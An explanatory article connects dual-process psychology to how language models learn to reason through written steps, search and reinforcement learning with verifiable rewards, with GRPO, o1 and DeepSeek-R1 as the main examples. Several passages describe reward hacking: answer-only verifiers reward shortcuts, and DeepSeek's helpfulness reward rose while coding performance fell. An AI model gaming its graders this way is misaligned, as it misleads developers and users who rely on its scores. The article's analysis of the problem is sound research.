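# Training AI to reason deliberately, and why training for test scores can teach it shortcuts

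## Fast and slow thinking in people and in language models

Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). AI researchers have borrowed the names, and they mostly use "System 2" for language models that write out a long stretch of reasoning before answering. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Psychologists usually illustrate the distinction with a short puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

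The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but a line of arithmetic shows that it is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Writing x for the price of the ball gives x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, noted that almost everyone who avoids 10 cents answers 5 cents, so catching the error is close to solving the problem.

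Frederick put the puzzle into a three-question test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none of the questions right and 17 per cent got all three. Several signs suggested that the wrong answer came first even for people who eventually got the right one. They had crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents in the margins, never the other way around. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better when the numbers prompted them to calculate, for example when a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

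### Dual-process theory and its critics

The idea of two kinds of thinking is old, but its modern form grew out of experiments on errors in logical reasoning. The psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed a dual-process account in the mid-1970s. Evans later separated heuristic processes, which pick out the information that seems relevant, from analytic processes, which then work on it. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the labels.

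These theorists describe System 2 as slow, sequential and rule-following. It is under the person's control, and it takes effort because it draws on a limited working memory. Frederick's example is finding the square root of 19,163. No number comes to mind, but someone who knows a procedure and has the patience to carry it out can get to 138.43. System 1 has the opposite traits, as when a student recognises a teacher's face. In the most common version of the theory, System 1 supplies a default answer and System 2 occasionally overrides it.

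The main criticism is that these features need not occur together. A process can be quick but intentional, or effortful but outside a person's awareness. The social psychologist John Bargh split "automatic" into four components (awareness, intention, efficiency and control) and argued that they occur in various combinations. Even the 10-cent answer combines features of both kinds of thinking. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, summarises 59 studies by Meyer and Frederick with more than 70,000 participants. Most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and they are often aware of doing so, which is hard to reconcile with calling the answer an unconscious hunch. Prompting people to reflect doesn't reliably change their answer either. When the experimenters told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half still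 kept that answer.

A related criticism targets the assumption that System 1 cannot produce the correct answer to such a problem and only deliberation can. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption exclusivity and rejects it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that ask for two responses. Participants first answer against a deadline, usually while holding something else in memory, which leaves little room for deliberation. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like. If the correct answer required deliberation, people who finish at 5 cents should start at 10. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies of this kind and found that many of those who finished with the right answer had already given it the first time.

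Researchers still dispute how often people reach correct answers by intuition. Correct answers are uncommon at either stage, so the finding describes a minority. *Slower is not always better*, a study of response times, found that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem did take longer than the intuitive wrong one. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), 201 people thought aloud during a non-mathematical version of the test, and most, but not all, of the correct answers involved reflection. De Neys concedes that no deadline can rule out a little quick deliberation, since the theory does not specify how many seconds an intuition may take. But he also cites a large study in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across a range of such tasks only from 62 to 52 per cent.

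Training can also turn a deliberate answer into an intuitive one. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave the puzzle to 104 people, and 21.2 per cent solved it. After an explanation a few sentences long, 68.3 per cent solved a similar problem about a banana and an apple. In the main experiments that followed, most trained participants got such problems right in their first, hurried response, and the effect lasted at least two months. So we cannot tell what kind of thinking produced an answer from its correctness or its speed. The same difficulty arises with language models, which are often scored only on their final answers.

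### How a language model writes, and how reward changes it

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore the product p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on. Each factor depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

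Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. A network with only this training is called a base model. It continues text plausibly, and a plausible continuation can be a common mistake. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, frequently gave the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Such errors encouraged the comparison with System 1.

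A newer model that answers 5 cents may have worked it out, or the puzzle and its solution may have appeared many times in its training text. Psychologists have the same difficulty telling reasoning from recall in people. Boissin and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 original participants because they already knew the problem and gave the right answer.

Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of training, in which a system tries things and shifts towards whatever scored well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, since its probabilities determine which tokens it writes. A grader, which can be a person, another model or a program, assigns a number called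 the reward, usually after a complete response. A verifier is a grader that checks correctness automatically, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests.

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem eight times, and six responses end in 10 cents and two in 5 cents. A verifier gives the two correct responses, those ending in 5 cents, a reward of 1 each and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the two correct ones more likely and responses like the other six less likely. Over many problems and many rounds, training raises the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], which is the average reward over prompts x and the model's responses y.

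Researchers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming often use the same kind of automatic check that was used in training.

### Bengio's programme and the route the field took

Rewarding written reasoning was one plan for giving neural networks System 2 abilities. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), proposed another in a 2019 talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. Bengio argued that deep learning had succeeded mainly at perception and other intuitive tasks, and had mostly learned from fixed datasets. In Bengio's view, it lacked reasoning, planning, a grasp of cause and effect, and systematic generalisation, the ability to recombine familiar parts in ways that never occurred in training. For example, a person who learns a new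 verb can immediately use it with "twice" or "backwards" without having heard those combinations. Bengio wanted networks to discover high-level concepts, like those people use in language, that would make this kind of reuse possible.

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, had already laid out the core of an architecture. One network reads the observations sₜ arriving at each moment t and keeps a very large internal summary:

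hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Another network draws a small selection from that summary:

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Here cₜ is the "conscious state". It holds only a handful of elements, which an attention mechanism picks out of hₜ in the light of the previous conscious state, and zₜ is random noise that lets the system try different selections. A further network, V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ), compares an earlier thought with the present state of affairs and estimates whether the thought was true. (Bengio's name for it is a "verifier network", but it checks the system's own predictions and has nothing to do with the verifiers that mark answers.)

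cₜ is deliberately small. Requiring useful predictions from only a few elements at a time forces the larger summary to contain elements worth selecting. Bengio's example is a pile of blocks about to fall. It is often easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table, and this single fact is worth knowing. Predicting where each block will land is nearly impossible, and predicting every pixel is hopeless. The 2019 talk connected this with the assumption that most high-level dependencies involve only a few variables each. It also stressed learning by acting, on the hypothesis that an agent's intervention changes only a few things in the world at once, so most of what the system has learned should still hold afterwards. Meta-learning, or learning across many tasks how to learn a new one, was meant to help the system recombine the parts in new ways.

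Bengio also pointed out a weakness in the obvious training signal, accurate prediction. If the attention mechanism were trained on nothing else, it would always settle on something trivially predictable, which would not help the system understand the world. Bengio suggested that the agent's actual reward should ultimately serve as the objective, but otherwise left open what a better one would be.

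Developers instead kept the next-token network, had it write its intermediate steps as ordinary text (a chain of thought), and rewarded it when a verifier accepted the final answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Writing out steps is appealing because it can break a problem into parts small enough to answer at a glance, as long division does.

Bengio's proposal has some common ground with today's language models, which rely heavily on attention. He also remarked that a sentence, like a conscious thought, involves just a few concepts. But he advised beginning with toy experiments that contained no language, to make sure that the training objective alone led the network to the right concepts. RLVR starts with a model already trained on human text and rewards it for correct answers. The model may learn causal concepts and systematic generalisation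 this way, but the reward does not target them directly.

### Three claims in "System 2 AI"

Calling a model a System 2 reasoner can mean that it takes longer to answer, that it behaves as a careful reasoner would, or that its inner process resembles human deliberation. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

Counting tokens or seconds is a simple way to establish that a model is taking longer. How long it takes is largely a setting, since current models let users or developers adjust the reasoning effort from none to high, as Halimeh and colleagues note. People have no such setting, and psychologists have trouble explaining how anyone knows when to stop and think. De Neys points out that the standard explanation is circular: System 2 is supposed to switch on when its answer conflicts with System 1's, but it would already have to be running to have an answer.

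Experiments can test whether a model behaves as a careful reasoner would. In one, Halimeh and colleagues simulated 3,600 shoppers in an online grocery store, using six models from three companies with reasoning either off or high. Some shoppers met a default option, a nudge that works on people automatically. Others met a social-influence nudge, which works through reflection. High reasoning weakened the effect of the default, as dual-process theory would suggest, but strengthened the effect of social influence. The improvement appeared mainly in the companies' flagship models and the deterioration mainly in their smaller ones. High reasoning also raised scores on a standard System 2 task, the usual measure of whether it is working, but one would not have guessed from those scores how it would change the effect of each nudge.

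Halimeh and colleagues use the reasoning setting as a stand-in for System 1 and System 2 only at the level of observable behaviour, and make no claim about what happens inside the models. Showing that the inner process resembles human deliberation would require examining the computation itself, because a chain of thought is output and may not describe how the network reached its answer. The human side of the comparison is hardly settled either, if the features of System 2 don't always occur together in people either.

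For anyone who relies on a model, the most important claim is that it behaves carefully, and rewarding correct answers is supposed to make that claim true. But a verifier that looks for "5 cents" gives the same reward to a model that sets up the equation, one that has memorised the puzzle, and one that halves the first number to come up. Halving works on every puzzle of this form, because the tempting answer is the total minus the difference and the correct answer is half of that. (Boissin and colleagues deliberately kept this rule out of their explanations.) The rule fails if the bat costs $1.00 instead of $1.00 more than the ball, because the ball then costs 10 cents. Unless the models are tested on a question like that, they all get the same score, which doesn't show whether the reward taught careful reasoning or a shortcut.

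## How written steps and search give a model room to deliberate

A language model that must answer the bat-and-ball puzzle immediately runs through its network only once before producing the first token of its answer, and the same is true for a much harder question. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. The bottom layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. At each position, a layer first uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. It then transforms the result with a small network of its own. The top layer's vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

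A computer can process all the positions within a layer at the same time, which makes transformers fast. But each layer depends on the output of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another. A longer prompt adds positions to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. Each new token is added to the input for the next run, so a result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom and all the layers can build on it. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as increasing the number of computations a model can do in sequence from the number of layers to the number of intermediate tokens it writes.

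Suppose a prompt describes a long series of shuffles of five cups and asks for their final order. If a model writes down the order after every shuffle, each step is easy because it needs only the last order and the next shuffle. A model that answers at once has to combine all the shuffles inside its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but each doubling of the list adds another round, while the number of layers is fixed. Checking whether a list contains an odd number of ones is easier because the order doesn't matter, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough.

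### What the theory proves

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. In their analysis, the number of layers stays fixed while the input length n varies. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, with the number of gates growing no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ includes neither keeping track of the five cups nor deciding whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another.

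If the number of written tokens can grow in proportion to n, the transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. The cups are a problem of this kind, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Letting the number grow only with the logarithm of n adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem for which it would help.

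The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so its chain of thought serves as the machine's memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, explains how this works. The network adds up the head's past moves to find its current position, looks for the latest step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

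These results depend on some idealisations. To show what transformers can do, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that attention spreads its weight equally over some earlier positions and ignores the rest, and they slightly changed how the network normalises its vectors. They also let the numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The claim that writing out steps adds power also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open in August 2026.

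Li and colleagues avoided relying on the conjecture by fixing the numerical precision, as real hardware does. Without a chain of thought, their transformers cannot compute a majority vote over inputs of unlimited length. If they write T tokens, and their vectors lengthen slightly as the input grows, they can simulate any circuit of T gates.

Both papers prove that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on three tasks that seem to require sequential work: composing permutations (as in the cups example), repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a logic circuit. The networks needed only a few layers when they used written steps, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed. However, the training data contained the correct steps for every problem, which are much harder to obtain for problems that people find difficult.

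### From one chain of thought to a search

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate the practical effect of written steps with a piece of algebra. What is the value of

((x² − 1)(x + 1)) / (x³ − x) − 1/x

at x = π? Leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude, never got this right when they answered at once. When the prompt told them to think step by step, they could begin by factorising:

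x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)

x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x + 1)

The fraction is then (x − 1)(x + 1)² divided by x(x − 1)(x + 1), which simplifies to (x + 1)/x. Subtracting 1/x leaves x/x, so the answer is 1 and does not depend on π.

The theorems do not imply that a single pass must fail here, because they concern inputs of unlimited length and this one is short. The example only shows that these models could do each step but not all of them at once. The choice of steps also matters, since putting 3.14159 into the formula gives 1 too, but only after a lot of long multiplication and division.

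Researchers first got models to write chains of thought by including worked examples in the prompt, and later found that the words "let's think step by step" were enough. Li and colleagues cite studies in which even examples with incorrect steps improved the answers. Part of the benefit may therefore come from writing at length, and it is unclear how much an answer depends on the particular steps before it.

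The only extra computation in step-by-step prompting is generating more tokens, but the model must be able to do each step reliably. The model also follows a single line of thought, so an early mistake stays in the text and influences everything after it.

One remedy is to sample many chains of thought and take the most common final answer, since correct chains should agree with each other more often than mistaken ones do. Xiang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, which they trained on solutions to mathematics problems and tested on 500 competition problems. When the model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, its accuracy rose from about 20 to about 40 per cent during training. With only 15 per cent of the training, a vote among 64 answers was more accurate than the fully trained model's single answer.

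Voting requires answers short enough to compare, such as numbers, and it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, 5 cents, a quarter of the time and 10 cents otherwise. Eight samples will include at least one correct answer 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), but 5 cents will win a majority less than 3 per cent of the time. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

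Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The Llama model's pass@64 was nearly 85 per cent, about twice its accuracy with a single answer. Some of the extra successes may have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Still, the model often produced a correct answer among the 64, and the problem was to recognise it.

A verifier can choose among several solutions. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N solutions to a question q, the verifier gives each solution S a score v(q, S) between 0 and 1, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If there are no tests to run and no known answer to compare with, the verifier is usually another trained model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. In the experiments that Xiang and colleagues review, trained verifiers did better than voting, and accuracy improved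 as N grew.

Best-of-N works well when checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems checking may be just as hard, or harder. A trained verifier also makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions favours any wrong one that the verifier overrates. The method also wastes computation, because the model finishes solutions that went wrong early on and writes the same correct opening repeatedly.

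Tree search reduces the waste by scoring unfinished solutions. After t steps, the state of the search is the question and the steps so far, (q, s₁, …, sₜ). A process reward model, a verifier for intermediate steps, estimates the chance that this state will lead to a correct answer. The program can then abandon an attempt that looks hopeless and return to an earlier state that looked promising. These two operations are enough to build any tree search.

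In the Game of 24, for example, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 1, 4, 6 and 8, a player who starts with 8 × 6 = 48 can't reach 24. A good process reward model would let the program drop that start immediately and try 8 − 4 = 4, which leaves 1 × 4 × 6 = 24. Xiang and colleagues reproduce results in which tree search was nearly four times as efficient on this game as sampling complete answers in parallel. Enough parallel samples would find the same solutions, so tree search saves computation without expanding the set of problems the model can solve.

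Training a model on the results of a search can give it some of the benefit of search without searching. Xiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues that tested a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The model solved 41.4 per cent of them without search and 51.9 per cent with tree search. After a further round of training, it solved 47.9 per cent without search. It solved 56.5 per cent with search once the researchers had also retrained the separate model that guided the search.

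Tree search requires a task that divides into steps, and a reliable way to estimate how an unfinished solution will turn out. It can fail when a crucial step looks pointless until much later, because the program may give up on the right path.

### What textbooks leave out

The 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad included a problem whose solution has such a step. It starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise around it until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. The question is whether the starting point and line can be chosen so that this "windmill" uses every point as a pivot infinitely many times.

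The answer is yes. The windmill can start on a line with about half of the other points on each side. Whenever the pivot changes, the old pivot ends up on the side the new one came from, so the number of points on each side stays the same. For any other point, some line through it also splits the points in half, and the windmill eventually becomes parallel to that line. Two parallel lines that split the points in the same way must be the same line, so the windmill passes through that point. This happens again on every turn.

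The proof uses no advanced mathematics, yet Xiang and colleagues call the problem one of the hardest in the competition. By their account, most contestants tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the outline of the set of points), and made no progress. Those who succeeded had experimented with many drawings. The opening step, halving the points, makes little sense to anyone who doesn't already know the rest of the proof. The finished proof is easy to find online, but hardly anyone discusses why the other approaches fail.

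Xiang and colleagues put the difference in terms of probabilities. An ordinary chain of thought treats the answer a as the outcome of steps s₁ to sₙ, each of which follows from the ones before:

p(a | q) ∝ ∫ p(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q) ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, q) dS

The product is the probability of one particular chain of steps, and the integral adds up the contributions of all possible chains. This is a fair description of school algebra, where following the textbook's steps in order really does lead to the answer. For hard problems, Xiang and colleagues add a series of latent thoughts z₁ to zₖ, which come before the solution and do not appear in it:

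p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | q) ∝ ∫ p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | z₁, …, zₖ, q) ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dZ

The product now describes the exploration, including guesses, checks and dead ends, that produces the steps and the answer together. Xiang and colleagues call this exploration the Meta Chain-of-Thought. A model trained on textbooks is given the question, the steps and the answer, but none of the exploration (the z's). To write the first line of the windmill proof as it would appear in a textbook, the model has to explore inside its layers, which can perform only a limited number of sequential operations.

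Some evidence fits this account. On HARP, a benchmark of competition mathematics, most 2024 models wrote solutions about as long as human ones, however hard the problem was. OpenAI's o1 models, early reasoning models, wrote about as much as people on the easiest problems and far more on the harder ones, where their lead over most other models also widened. The extra text may have been exploration, but its length doesn't prove that, and o1 was also trained differently from the other models. Xiang and colleagues also concede that a network can probably do part of the exploration internally. They note that advanced models already seemed to gain nothing from extra sampling on easy benchmarks.

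The proposed fix is to train models on the exploration itself. It builds on the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which a model writes chains of thought for questions with known answers, a program keeps the chains that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those before the next round. In the new version, a search procedure works on each problem until it finds a solution. If the solution passes a check, the program writes out the whole search as one long text, including the dead ends. Training then increases log π(Z, S | q), the log-probability that the model π assigns to both the search Z and the solution S, given the problem q.

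A model that has learned from such texts should be able to try an approach, see that it fails and go back, without a separate program to manage the search. It can also refer to its earlier attempts to avoid repeating them, although Xiang and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models often repeat them. They hope that training by reward will lead the model to better ways of searching than the ones it copied. But the check applies only to the finished solution, and if it covers only the final answer, a search that reaches the right number through a faulty step goes into the training data along with the sound ones.

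### Reasoning without readable steps

Written tokens carry little information from one step to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector the model uses to choose it typically contains thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore let models compute for longer without writing anything. A looped transformer, for example, sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so results return to the bottom layer without being turned into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises proofs that such loops can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a chain of thought adds little, and loops can compute strictly more.

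A cruder method is to pad the prompt with meaningless characters. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted between 16 and 8,192 spaces, full stops or other fillers near the end of the prompt, next to the word "Answer:". They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without training them for this. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and the larger ones generally gained much less.

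Fillers worked better before "Answer:" than after it, and the best character varied from model to model. With more than 1,024 fillers, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20 and 30 per cent, roughly the result of guessing among four options. The gain of 12.4 points was the best of many combinations, so it probably overstates what a user could expect from a setting chosen in advance.

Filler tokens also add less than written steps or loops. A row of full stops is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The network can do more work in parallel at the extra positions, but it cannot run a longer chain of operations that build on one another.

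If the intermediate steps are vectors or full stops, a program can still choose among the final answers by voting or with a verifier. But a process reward model that reads text cannot score the steps, and a person cannot find the line where a solution went wrong. A readable chain of thought gives people something to check, even if it is unfaithful. For example, a model that gets the price of the ball by halving 10 cents might write that step in its chain of thought. If it writes a row of full stops instead, the reader sees only "5 cents".

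## How rewarding correct answers trains long reasoning

Step-by-step prompting, voting and search get more correct answers out of a model without changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts the parameters until the model writes long, useful reasoning on its own. RLVR requires questions whose answers a program can check, but nobody has to write out the reasoning.

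### One round of training

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company used it to train reasoning models.

In each round, the model writes a group of responses to a question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The responses differ because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A verifier compares each final answer with the known correct answer and assigns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

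The algorithm then turns the rewards r₁ to r_G of the G responses into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation gives these values for other groups of 16:

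| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

If only one of the 16 responses is correct, it therefore counts for more than twice as much as each correct response does when four are correct. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

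Next, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average ones less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a chain of thought contains a mistake, then a correction, then the right answer, the update makes the mistake more likely along with the correction. Over many samples, this effect should average out, because mistakes are more common in responses that fail and corrections are more common in those that succeed.

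Clipping is one of two safeguards that limit how far the model can move. DeepSeek's program generates 8,192 responses at a time, splits them into 16 batches, and updates the model after each batch. By the last batch, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. The algorithm therefore divides the new model's probability of a response by the old model's, and clips this ratio at a set limit. Beyond that limit, making a good response even more likely brings no further gain. Guo and colleagues set the limit for their main model very high, at 11 times the old probability. They found that a low limit removed the learning signal from many tokens, while too high a limit could make training unstable.

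The other safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek gave it a small weight and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so over thousands of steps the model could still end up far from where it began.

GRPO needs fewer computing resources than the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially difficult for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In their comparison on competition mathematics, carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO, so GRPO's main benefit was that it used fewer resources.

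When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the rest of the response doesn't affect its advantage. If only four of 16 responses to the bat-and-ball puzzle give the correct answer, 5 cents, all four get an advantage of +1.73, whether they set up the equation or halved the tempting answer of 10 cents.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited its abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, but OpenAI did not otherwise explain how it had trained the model. The main test was the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems. With one response per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent, and a vote among 64 responses raised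 this to 83 per cent.

o1's accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think, although each further gain required multiplying the computation. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when it got stuck. But the company did not name the algorithm or describe the reward. It also showed users summaries of the chains of thought and hid the raw text. Its reasons included protecting its competitive advantage and being able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

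DeepSeek gave a public demonstration in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its researchers trained the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, as Xiang and colleagues found in textbooks, and the researchers suspected that imitating these solutions would limit what the model could discover.

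DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each part. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither score depended on what the reasoning contained or how long it was. The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. For mathematics, the verifier compared final answers with the correct ones, and for programming it ran the code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

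Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 responses, or about 5.3 million responses in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems at five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90 to 95 per cent on the three easiest levels. Its accuracy on the hardest level climbed more slowly, from about 55 to 90 per cent.

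The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If responses that include a check or a second attempt succeed more often on difficult questions, they will have positive advantages more often, and training will make checks and second attempts more common.

Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. Longer responses may account for some of the increase. The model hardly used "wait" at first, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait", announced an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

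Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in thinking time entirely to the model's own adaptation. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which they report caused a jump in both accuracy and length. The model's use of the word "wait" began to surge at about the same time.

The model may not have invented these habits either. DeepSeek collected the base model's training text from web pages and e-books, and acknowledges that this text included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models and a great deal of worked reasoning. The starting model also mattered. When DeepSeek tried the same training on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the responses grew longer but became repetitive, and accuracy on the AIME did not improve meaningfully. Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training adds new ability or brings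 out what the base model could already do.

### Why DeepSeek used rules to grade reasoning

Grading by fixed rules limits training to questions with checkable answers. A neural reward model, a network trained to predict how good a response is, could grade almost anything. But Guo and colleagues avoided using these models on reasoning tasks, to score either final answers or intermediate steps, because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader.

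Best-of-N sampling also favours answers that the grader overrates, but reinforcement learning makes answers of that kind more common in the next round. Developers can retrain the reward model to correct its mistakes, but this takes more computation and complicates the process.

Rules also take work to set up. Programming-contest sites keep their full sets of tests private, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generated test inputs. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. This makes the verifier stricter, but a wrong program that passes every remaining test still gets the full reward.

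DeepSeek did encounter reward hacking when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, to be helpful as well as correct. It had no known answers to check a poem or a piece of advice against, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judged which response in each pair was better, repeating the judgement four times with the order of the responses randomised. The researchers also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer ones.

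Even so, as training continued, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. Guo and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. It could also be a trade-off, in which becoming more helpful made the model worse at programming. The two trends alone don't show which explanation is right. DeepSeek dealt with the problem by using the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

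### What the full R1 pipeline added

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek first collected several thousand of R1-Zero's responses with correct answers. Human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate the rewritten responses. The next stage was reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

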